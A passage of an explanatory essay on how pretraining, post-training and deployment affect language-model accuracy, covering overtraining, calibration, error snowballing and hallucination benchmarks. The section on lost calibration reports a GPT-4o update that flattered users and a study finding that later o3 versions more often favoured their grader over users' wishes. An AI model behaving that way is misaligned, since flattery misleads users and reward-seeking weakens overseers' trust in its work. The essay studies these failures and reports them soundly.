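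The smaller models were also often older, and Dasu and colleagues ran every model with up to 32 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision. A fairer comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have a similar training recipe, although their precision still differed. Each fabricated answers to 46% of the impossible requests. The larger model fabricated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%), but no less often on nonexistent packages and features (80% against 79%).

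DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, fabricated nothing on the solvable tasks but fabricated answers to all 22 requests involving nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. When asked about one of these packages, dotenv-vault-lite, it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Across all 17 models, though, those that fabricated less on solvable tasks also tended to fabricate less on impossible ones (correlation 0.64), with large exceptions such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

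MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, did best on impossible requests, fabricating answers to only 23% of them. But on 28 of the 361 prompts, including 8 with a solution, it used its entire output limit on reasoning and never answered.

Invented packages are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often make up, then wait for developers to install it. For a model of any size, software can catch many invented packages by checking each name against the official registry. But in 43% of the study's fabrications, the code could run and the falsehood was in a comment, a name or the explanation, where a registry check would not find it.

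## How post-training can undo gains from pretraining

Few people use base models directly, so for most users the gains from more pretraining matter only if they survive post-training. Sometimes they don't, although the fourth premise is that they do. In the best-documented case, pretraining on 700 billion extra tokens improved the base model but made the assistant built from it worse.

### Catastrophic overtraining

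In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned publicly released checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations, and chose the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each checkpoint.

The base model improved on every test as pretraining went on, but the fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining did not improve the fine-tuned model.

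The researchers called this catastrophic overtraining, although the decline was only 2% or 3%. It appeared when pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, and it appeared again with a second set of instructions. When they taught the model to interpret images instead, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on images but lowered its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a milder effect. With longer pretraining, fine-tuned models kept getting better at predicting conversations like those in the fine-tuning data, but their loss on a different set of chats levelled off or rose slightly.

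Springer and colleagues found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be immune, or they may need more data before the problem appears. OLMo-1B began to decline at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter models were trained on at most about 430. If the number of tokens at which decline begins grows in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that threshold at around 17 trillion tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so some released models might be close to the threshold, but nobody has shown that it grows in proportion to size.

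### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one training run, during which the learning rate fell, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to each model's parameters and measured how much worse it became at predicting web text.

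The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Early on, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so even the noisy versions got better with more data. Later the sensitivity grew faster, and the noisy versions got worse. Their perplexity therefore followed a U-shaped curve. With more noise, the curve turned upwards after fewer tokens.

The researchers also proved that this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s². But noise then distorts the new pattern too, which adds a cost of about c × s, where c depends on the amount of noise. The change in the noisy model's loss is therefore at least

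s × (c − s)

If c is 0.5, a pattern of strength 1 lowers the noisy loss by at most 0.5, while a pattern of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Without noise, learning any pattern lowers the loss. A base model can therefore keep improving by learning weaker and weaker patterns that make it worse after any disturbance.

Fine-tuning also moves the parameters, though not randomly, and at a fixed learning rate it gave the same U-shaped curve. A lower learning rate did less damage, but sometimes the model then learned less of the new task. Even at the learning rate that worked best for the new task, long pretraining eventually made models fine-tuned on four of six datasets worse at predicting web text. On two of the six, the models also became worse at the new task.

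### The learning-rate schedule

More recent work explains the fragility by the shape of the loss around the finished base model. In some models the loss rises steeply when the parameters move, and in others it rises gently. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a study that Springer co-supervised, use this approximation:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

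The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and the curvature is how sharply the loss bends in that direction. Two base models can have the same loss but different curvature. If fine-tuning moves both equally far, the one with twice the curvature loses twice as much of what it learned. Halving the distance reduces the damage by three-quarters.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trace the high curvature to the drop in learning rate that developers usually apply towards the end of pretraining to reduce the loss. In two open models that kept a constant rate for most of their training, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, the estimated curvature stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers conclude that the falling learning rate causes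 overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone.

They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The two causes are also hard to separate completely. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. However, a longer run also has more steps at low learning rates, which might explain the difference.

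If Rofin and colleagues are right, a developer who never lowers the learning rate should get a worse base model but a better assistant. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared a constant learning rate with several schedules that lowered it, and found this pattern. The table shows the constant rate's results relative to the best other schedule on each measure. The final column averages scores on TruthfulQA, MMLU and AlpacaEval.

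| Model size | Held-out loss after pretraining | Base model's task score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The gain for the smaller model is too small to mean much on its own. But the differences in loss are large, considering that doubling the data for a model of Chinchilla's size lowers the loss by only about 0.02. A developer choosing between these base models by loss would have rejected the ones that made the best assistants.

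### Whether developers can avoid the damage

Several other changes to pretraining also help. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of weight decay during pretraining. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

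Watts and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization. At each training step, this method finds a small change to the parameters that would raise the loss, then adjusts the model to lower the loss even with that change applied. They used it to pretrain a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned the model on computer code. Its loss on web text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a model pretrained in the ordinary way. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining data. Models pretrained with this method showed no sign of overtraining in the range they tested.

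The method roughly doubles the compute needed for training, but developers can limit it to the end of training. Watts and colleagues used it on OLMo-2-1B for only the last 50 billion tokens, after the model had trained on 4 trillion. As a result, the model lost 31% less general ability when it was fine-tuned on mathematics.

Developers can also fine-tune at a lower learning rate. In four models with a billion parameters each, Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates preserved more general ability, even when the models learned the fine-tuning data equally well. Another option is to mix some ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, which researchers call replay. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can even help with the new task. In small models, fine-tuning with replay matched fine-tuning without it on up to 1.87 times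 as many new examples. Replay also raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at navigating websites by up to 4.5%. Kotha and Liang did not test whether replay prevents overtraining.

Developers can therefore probably avoid most of the damage, at least in models of the sizes studied so far. But with several of the remedies, they accept a higher pretraining loss to get a better assistant. So it is still reasonable to claim that more data helps, but a lower loss is weaker evidence that it has.

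Some evidence also suggests that larger models are less fragile. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a greater share of these changes improved the score on a given task. But changes that helped with one task often hurt others, and some of the improvement came from better formatting of answers. The experiment varied model size, not the amount of pretraining. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, does vary the amount of pretraining data. In its simplified model, more pretraining data improves accuracy after fine-tuning and makes the result less sensitive to wrong labels in the fine-tuning examples.

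### Choosing a checkpoint

More pretraining can also help an assistant when the base model seems to have stopped improving. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of an open model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Its developers briefly fine-tuned checkpoints saved during training, mostly on mathematics, science and code, and tested them before and after fine-tuning.

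| Pretraining tokens | Average score of base model | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion | Flat, near 61 | Rose from 65.3 to 66.8 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion | Roughly flat, near 65 | Rose from 70.5 to 72.9 |

The two columns come from different sets of tests, so only their trends can be compared. Scores after fine-tuning kept improving with more pretraining, the opposite of catastrophic overtraining, up to nearly four times as many tokens as OLMo-1B was trained on. A developer who looked only at the base model's scores might have stopped training too early.

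Those scores also did not reliably predict how individual checkpoints would rank after fine-tuning. Among 13 earlier checkpoints, the rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80, but among 10 later ones it was only 0.44. In the earlier group, the best base model came third after fine-tuning, and the sixth-best came first. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

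A later checkpoint can also be worse. Wen and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3 switched abruptly between doing a task and copying a pattern, compared a checkpoint that had done well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, with one that had done badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint answered 36.3% of questions correctly on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while the later one answered 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint also scored higher on resisting attacks in which someone writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue (53% against 21%). It also beat the final checkpoint on these tests.

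The comparison shows that a developer can add 400 billion tokens of the same kind of text and end up with a worse starting point for post-training. But the researchers picked the two checkpoints for their unusual scores, so the model may not have been getting worse in general.

The difference between two checkpoints may not appear until late in post-training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, at most 1% of what it had already seen. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of one another on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. The same further training, whether preference optimization or reinforcement learning, then produced very different results across the six copies.

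Longer supervised fine-tuning can also make a model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning, even when it raises the model's score. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest score was always the worst starting point. At its best, it solved about 48% of problems within ten attempts, while a checkpoint with only one epoch of fine-tuning reached 81%. This is probably because the highest-scoring checkpoint rarely varied its answers, and reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model produces it. A DeepSeek model in the same study did not show this reversal.

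What reinforcement learning improves also depends heavily on the base model. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 training runs on two small mathematical models. Runs by different groups on the same model tended to improve the same rarely solved problems, but the two models' improvements across problems had a correlation of only 0.25. Two base models with similar average scores could therefore become assistants with quite different strengths.

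### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning can make a model state more falsehoods, even when every training example is true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share whose answers it had not learned in pretraining. The model learned these answers much more slowly than familiar ones, and its hallucinations increased in proportion to the number it learned.

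A common explanation is that such examples teach models to guess. If a model has no information about someone's birthplace, an example that gives the answer trains it to state a birthplace without any basis. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes related work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples from their fine-tuning. If those examples had said "I don't know", the same tendency could have made the models more truthful.

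Learning new facts during fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model soon reached 93% accuracy on questions about facts it already knew but had not seen in fine-tuning. Its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as it began to learn new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy stayed stable, so the new facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning itself.

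*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) may explain the problem. As soon as models learned facts about some people, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. Fine-tuning on new people took many steps to correct these confident errors. Meanwhile, the models quickly lost much of what they had learned about people during pretraining. Replaying old facts during fine-tuning only partly prevented this loss.

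More pretraining should reduce this problem. Suppose a company fine-tunes its models on 10,000 factual answers. If a model can already give 70% of them correctly, 3,000 are new to it, while a model that can give 85% has only 1,500 new ones. If hallucination rises in proportion to the number of new facts, the increase is half as large for the second model. The company could also test which answers its model can already give and remove the others from the fine-tuning data.

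### Lost calibration and the wish to please

Pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated, but post-training with rewards does not, because it favours whichever response scores highest. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives the classic example. On a set of exam questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was under 1 percentage point before post-training and about 7 points after. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on the six more recent models mentioned earlier.

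Lower calibration makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to when it should abstain, so the model loses some of the self-knowledge it gained in pretraining. Lower calibration doesn't by itself make the model's answers less accurate.

Rewards can also favour falsehoods directly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a model trained on their ratings may learn sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had looked good in the company's standard tests and in a trial with users.

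A model can also learn to seek a high score from the system that grades it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. If a grader rewards confident answers that it can't check, more training of this kind could make a model less truthful.

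More pretraining text is unlikely to fix either problem, because a model that knows more may just be better at finding reasons to praise a user's bad business plan.

### When post-training makes models more truthful

Post-training is also the main way to make a model more truthful than the text it learned from. Developers can reward a model for abstaining on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The results described earlier, such as the fall in false answers from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, show how much room there is for such improvement.

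Post-training can also improve accuracy, mainly by helping a model use the knowledge it already has. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning helps them use it more efficiently. In the experiment where accuracy fell by 15 points, it had first reached 93% within one or two epochs, largely because the model learned the format of the questions.

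The fourth premise is therefore more secure for knowledge than for truthfulness. Most of what a large model learns from additional text probably survives competent post-training, and developers have several ways to protect it. Whether the assistant states that knowledge honestly, and admits when it doesn't know something, depends on what its developers reward. Two companies could start from the same base model and release assistants that differ greatly in how often they make false statements.

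## Why errors build up in long answers, conversations and repeated questions

Even if an assistant keeps everything its base model learned, the argument still depends on its fifth premise, that the gains carry over to real use. People ask assistants for long answers, ask follow-up questions and later repeat earlier questions, but the loss measures only how well a model predicts one token at a time in text that somebody else wrote.

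### Continuing a model's own text

Suppose a training document says that a chemist was born in Graz, where her father taught at the university. A model that gives "Graz" a low probability receives a large penalty on that token, but the text it continues still contains the right city. When a deployed model writes the biography itself, any mistake it makes stays in the text it continues. If it writes "Vienna", it may go on to give the father a post at the University of Vienna.

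Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for the problems that this difference causes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model makes an early mistake and then generates claims to support it that it could identify as false if given them separately.

Small error rates add up even without snowballing. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the whole answer is right only 36% of the time (0.95^20). A model with half the error rate would get the whole answer right 60% of the time, but this would fall back to 36% if the user asked for an answer twice as long.

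Now suppose that a false claim raises the chance that the next one is false from 5% to 50%. The chance that the whole answer is right is still 36%, because the effect only starts after a first mistake. But the average number of false claims rises from 1 to about 1.7, and they tend to occur together. Held-out loss doesn't measure this effect, because human-written text contains none of the model's own mistakes.

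### Errors within a single answer

Chakrabarti measured how the share of false claims changes from the start of an answer to the end. The study compared 11 assistants from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. It varied model size, not the amount of training data. For three tests, the assistants wrote biographies (FActScore), answers on 401 varied topics (LongFact++) and descriptions of 48 subjects from real chatbot conversations (WildHallucinations). Claude split the answers into separate claims and checked each one against web pages. Claims that the evidence did not support counted as false.

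Chakrabarti concludes that bigger language models are less reliable. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The figures for the end of an answer are calculated from the published ones. The figures describe a typical answer, so they don't average exactly to the overall share of false claims.

| Parameters | False claims at start | False claims at end | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise | Odds multiplied by |
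|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% | 2.7 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% | 2.2 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% | 3.1 |

On this test, larger models made false claims less often at every point in an answer. Even at the end of an answer, the largest model made them less than half as often as the smallest did at the start.

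The case for declining reliability depends on the relative rise in the share of false claims, which makes weak models look steadier than they are. On biographies, 90% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's claims were false at the start, so the relative rise would have been only 11% even if every claim at the end had been false. Chakrabarti's most striking figure, that the decline grows up to 39 times with size, comes from comparing this model's 5.8% rise with the largest Qwen3 model's 230%.

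The odds, or the number of false claims for each true one, have no such ceiling. Over a biography, the odds rose by a factor of 2.3 for the smaller model and 5.2 for the larger one. On LongFact++, most of the increase with model size had occurred by 4 billion parameters. Larger models do seem to get worse faster relative to where they start, but the effect is much smaller than the headline suggests.

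The larger Qwen3 model did worse overall in two comparisons. On biographies, the evidence supported 67.2% of claims by the 14-billion-parameter model and 65.1% by the 32-billion one. On the subjects from chatbot conversations, the figures were 42.3% and 37.1%. Both times, the larger model started with fewer false claims but ended with more. With only 64 biographies and 48 subjects, these differences could be due to chance. In the Llama and OLMo families, the evidence supported a greater share of the larger models' claims on all three tests.

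Accuracy could also decline within an answer even if earlier errors don't cause later ones. A biography usually begins with well-known facts, such as a person's nationality and profession, and gets to obscure details later. If a small model gets even the well-known facts wrong, its accuracy has less room to fall.

To look for snowballing more directly, Chakrabarti compared claims that followed a true claim with claims that followed a false one, using only answers that contained both. For the smallest Qwen3 model, 74% of claims after a true one were false, compared with 80% after a false one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The ratio of the second figure to the first rose from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The gap was 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 for each of the three larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter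 model was still less likely to make a false claim right after a mistake than the smallest model was after a true claim.

This pattern could arise even if one error doesn't cause the next, because neighbouring claims are often about the same thing. A model with no information about a scientist's childhood, for example, will probably get several details of it wrong in a row.

### Bias and spread

Chakrabarti's explanation depends on comparing each model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. For each word that the model might write next, the disagreement between them is

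δ = ln(model's probability) − ln(stronger model's probability)

The bias is the average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The spread, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is the variance of δ. The average of δ² equals the squared bias plus the spread.

Suppose a model is about to name the chemist's birthplace and gives Graz and Vienna a probability of 50% each. If the stronger model gives each city 40% and leaves 20% for others, δ is 0.22 for both, so the bias is 0.22 and the spread is zero. If the stronger model instead gives Graz 80% and Vienna 20%, the bias is still 0.22, but δ now depends heavily on which city the model draws. It is −0.47 for Graz and 0.92 for Vienna, so the spread is 0.48. The model's own probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart from those probabilities alone.

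The spread and the squared bias both shrank as Qwen3 models grew, but the squared bias shrank faster, so the spread's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. This is partly arithmetic. When two models are already similar, halving every δ cuts the spread to about a quarter and the squared bias to about a sixteenth. The spread's share would therefore eventually rise for any model that became more like the one it was compared with.

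How long the disagreement with the stronger model lasts is more informative. At the start of an answer's first false claim, the model's uncertainty rose sharply, then lost half of that increase within one token. The disagreement took three to five tokens to lose half of its increase. After a wrong word, the model quickly becomes more certain about how to continue, although its predictions still differ from the stronger model's.

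This could make false claims harder to detect in long answers. Chakrabarti tested a detector that compares each claim with 25 other answers from the same model and flags it if they disagree. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as those that came first in a series, but their detector scores were 28% to 34% lower. The scores may also have been lower because the other answers didn't mention the later details. In either case, asking the model again is less useful for checking a long biography than for checking a single birthday.

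In another experiment, Chakrabarti narrowed the spread while a model was writing. Whenever the stronger model was confident about a word that the smaller model had underrated, the software narrowed the spread for two tokens and kept the bias the same. This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate of false claims fell from 35% to 13%. Widening the spread did not help in the four models that allowed a fair comparison.

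That is better evidence that unlucky choices of words lead to later errors. However, Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and four of the models had only about 20 answers each. Some of the stronger model's knowledge may also have affected the answers, since the method uses its scores for every candidate word. For the same reason, the experiment shows what might be possible but does not offer a way to improve a deployed assistant with little computation.

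A second version of the experiment is less convincing. Chakrabarti took answers with two false claims in a row and narrowed the spread between them. The second claim was then no longer false in 21% to 60% of cases. But in ordinary answers by three of the Qwen3 models, 32% to 50% of the claims that followed a false one were true, so generating the second claim again without this change might have worked about as well.

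### Conversations with follow-up questions

Web search has made single factual questions much easier for language models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly. They built a harder test from 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, so each conversation contains three answers.

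Except in programming, the model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge extracts claims from the answers, finds the sources and reads them in full where necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination if the judge can't find the source or the source doesn't support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, which may include true claims that are badly cited.

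For programming, the rate is the share of whole answers that contain an invented package, function or installation command. The table shows results for two leading models from late 2025, both using reasoning.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
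| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The averages are far worse than one would expect from the scores on short questions. Search helped greatly with research and medicine, but it made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases and Claude slightly worse at programming. It mainly prevented invented references. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Research papers are often PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

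Larger and newer models did better. The average rate without search was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full-sized GPT-5 without reasoning. As in Chakrabarti's results, the models with more knowledge also made fewer unsupported claims in long answers. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training data, and companies have released stronger models since.

More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude's rate hardly changed. Both models also cited more sources when they reasoned longer, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

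Hallucination rates rose from one answer to the next in the three subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. Harder questions could also contribute, since users naturally follow up by asking for more detail, and models do worst on obscure details. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. The researchers explain that a request to build something soon narrows to fixing one function, which leaves the model less to invent.

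A separate experiment with 350 short questions supports the idea that models have trouble with obscure details. Models declined questions about invented artworks or research papers more often than questions about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains just enough about the little-known items to make a model guess. More training data could therefore cause a model to give wrong answers about a subject it would previously have declined to answer questions about, until it has learned enough to answer correctly.

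The researchers had two people check more than 120 claims about research papers. The automated judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% of decisions about content. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions, so the judge was a little less reliable than a person. Nobody made the same comparison for law or medicine.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

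Mistakes also add up when a company uses a model for the same kind of task thousands of times. One model with 97% accuracy might fail the same 3% of questions every time, while another might have a 3% chance of failing any question each time it is asked. If each question is asked four times, the first model answers 97% of the questions correctly all four times, but the second does so for only about 89% (0.97^4).

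The less consistent model can have the lower loss. Suppose the first model gives the right answer a probability of 1 on 97% of questions and 0.01 on the other 3%. Its average loss on the answers is 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the second model. Scattered errors are easier to correct, though, because a developer can run the model several times and take the most common answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measures this kind of consistency. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. An easier measure requires only one right answer to each question in four attempts.

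The researchers tested 18 models and published the results on 24 November 2026. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They passed every family on the easier measure, so each question was within their ability, but when every attempt had to be right, they passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of families, averaging 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

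If errors were spread evenly at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, and would need about 99.5% accuracy to pass 92.4% of families. The leading models did better than this because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions, which they sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Weaker models were far less consistent. Twelve of the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each passed at least 98.5% of families on the easier measure, but the lowest-scoring one passed only 18.6% when every attempt had to be right.

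The test probably overstates how often leading models fail on ordinary easy questions. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions that would seem absurd to get wrong.

Most of the remaining mistakes had little to do with knowledge. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Errors in interpreting images made up 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% that involved position, direction or a path, and 23% that involved counting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Training on more text about a kind of object is also unlikely to help a model count those objects in a photograph.

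## How accuracy holds up with real users and a changing world

Developers usually test models on fixed lists of clear questions, but users' questions change with the news and are often vague or incomplete. The fifth premise holds only if gains in accuracy persist under these distribution shifts.

### Training text, test questions and real requests

The table uses made-up examples about the British state pension to show how the text changes between training and use.

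| Text | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Developers collect it, and the model learns from it | A government page on pension rates, saved in 2024 |
| Held-out text | Developers set it aside from the same collection | A newspaper article on pensions from the same year |
| Benchmark questions | Test-makers write them, with an answer key | "How much is the full state pension per week?" |
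| Real requests | Users type them | "mum is 66 in march, been in spain since 2009, what will she get" |

Held-out text has almost the same distribution as training text because both come from the same collection. Benchmark questions differ much more from the training text, and real requests differ from both. The request in the table doesn't mention how many years the mother paid into the British system, although the answer depends on it, and held-out loss can't show whether a model will ask the user for that number.

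Even when every question is clear, a change in the mix of questions can lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers 95% of common questions and 50% of rare ones correctly. On a test where one question in ten is rare, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%. If four in ten of its users' questions are rare, its accuracy in use is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%, even though it answers each kind of question as accurately as it did on the test.

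The shift can also mean that the model with the higher test score is less accurate in use. A second model that answers 93% of common questions and 60% of rare ones correctly would score 89.7% on the test, slightly below the first. In use, it would answer 79.8% of questions correctly, nearly three percentage points more than the first.

Consumer tests suggest that chatbots do worse on real questions about less commonly covered subjects. Which?, a British consumer organization, asked five chatbots questions about money and found that they did better on simple ones whose answers were easy to find online. They scored highest on paying off debt, how equity release works and the amount of the state pension. On travel, where the rules have many exceptions, Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot wrongly said passengers could get a full refund for any cancelled or delayed flight. ChatGPT said travel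 insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states, although it isn't for travellers who don't need a visa.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, found similar unevenness in answers to questions about public services. All the models it tested varied greatly in quality and had a "long tail" of unreliable answers. Giving the models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to answer correctly in 57% of cases. These tests used different questions and marking schemes, so their results can't show which subject is hardest.

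### Facts that change after training

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. A model whose training text ended in 2024 could only have learned that Francis was pope.

Adding more text from before the cutoff would make this model more confident in an answer that is now false. Suppose the extra text raises its probability for "Francis" from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowers its probability for "Leo" from 0.01 to 0.001. Its loss on "Francis" in held-out text from 2024 falls from 0.05 to 0.01, while its loss on "Leo" in an article from June 2025 rises from 4.6 to 6.9. A developer who tested only on the older text would see an improvement.

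In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained language models on news and scientific writing up to a certain date, then tested them on later text. Predictions got worse the further the test text was from the training period. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, but updating them with newer text helped.

New text doesn't replace what a model has already learned. If 10,000 pages in a collection name Francis as pope and 2,000 name Leo, Leo's share is 17%. Adding another 10,000 old pages that name Francis would reduce it to 9%. A model can learn to give more weight to recent pages if the text indicates when they were written, but many pages have no date.

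A model's knowledge of a subject may also end well before its official cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared how well models predicted versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different months. The version a model predicts best shows roughly when its knowledge of the subject ends. That date was often earlier than the developer's announced cutoff, partly because new crawls of the web contain a lot of old text.

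### What web search fixes and the errors it adds

A search tool lets an assistant read current pages before it answers, so it can name a new pope without further training. Search also helps with facts the model never learned, which is why GPT-5 did much better on SimpleQA with search than without.

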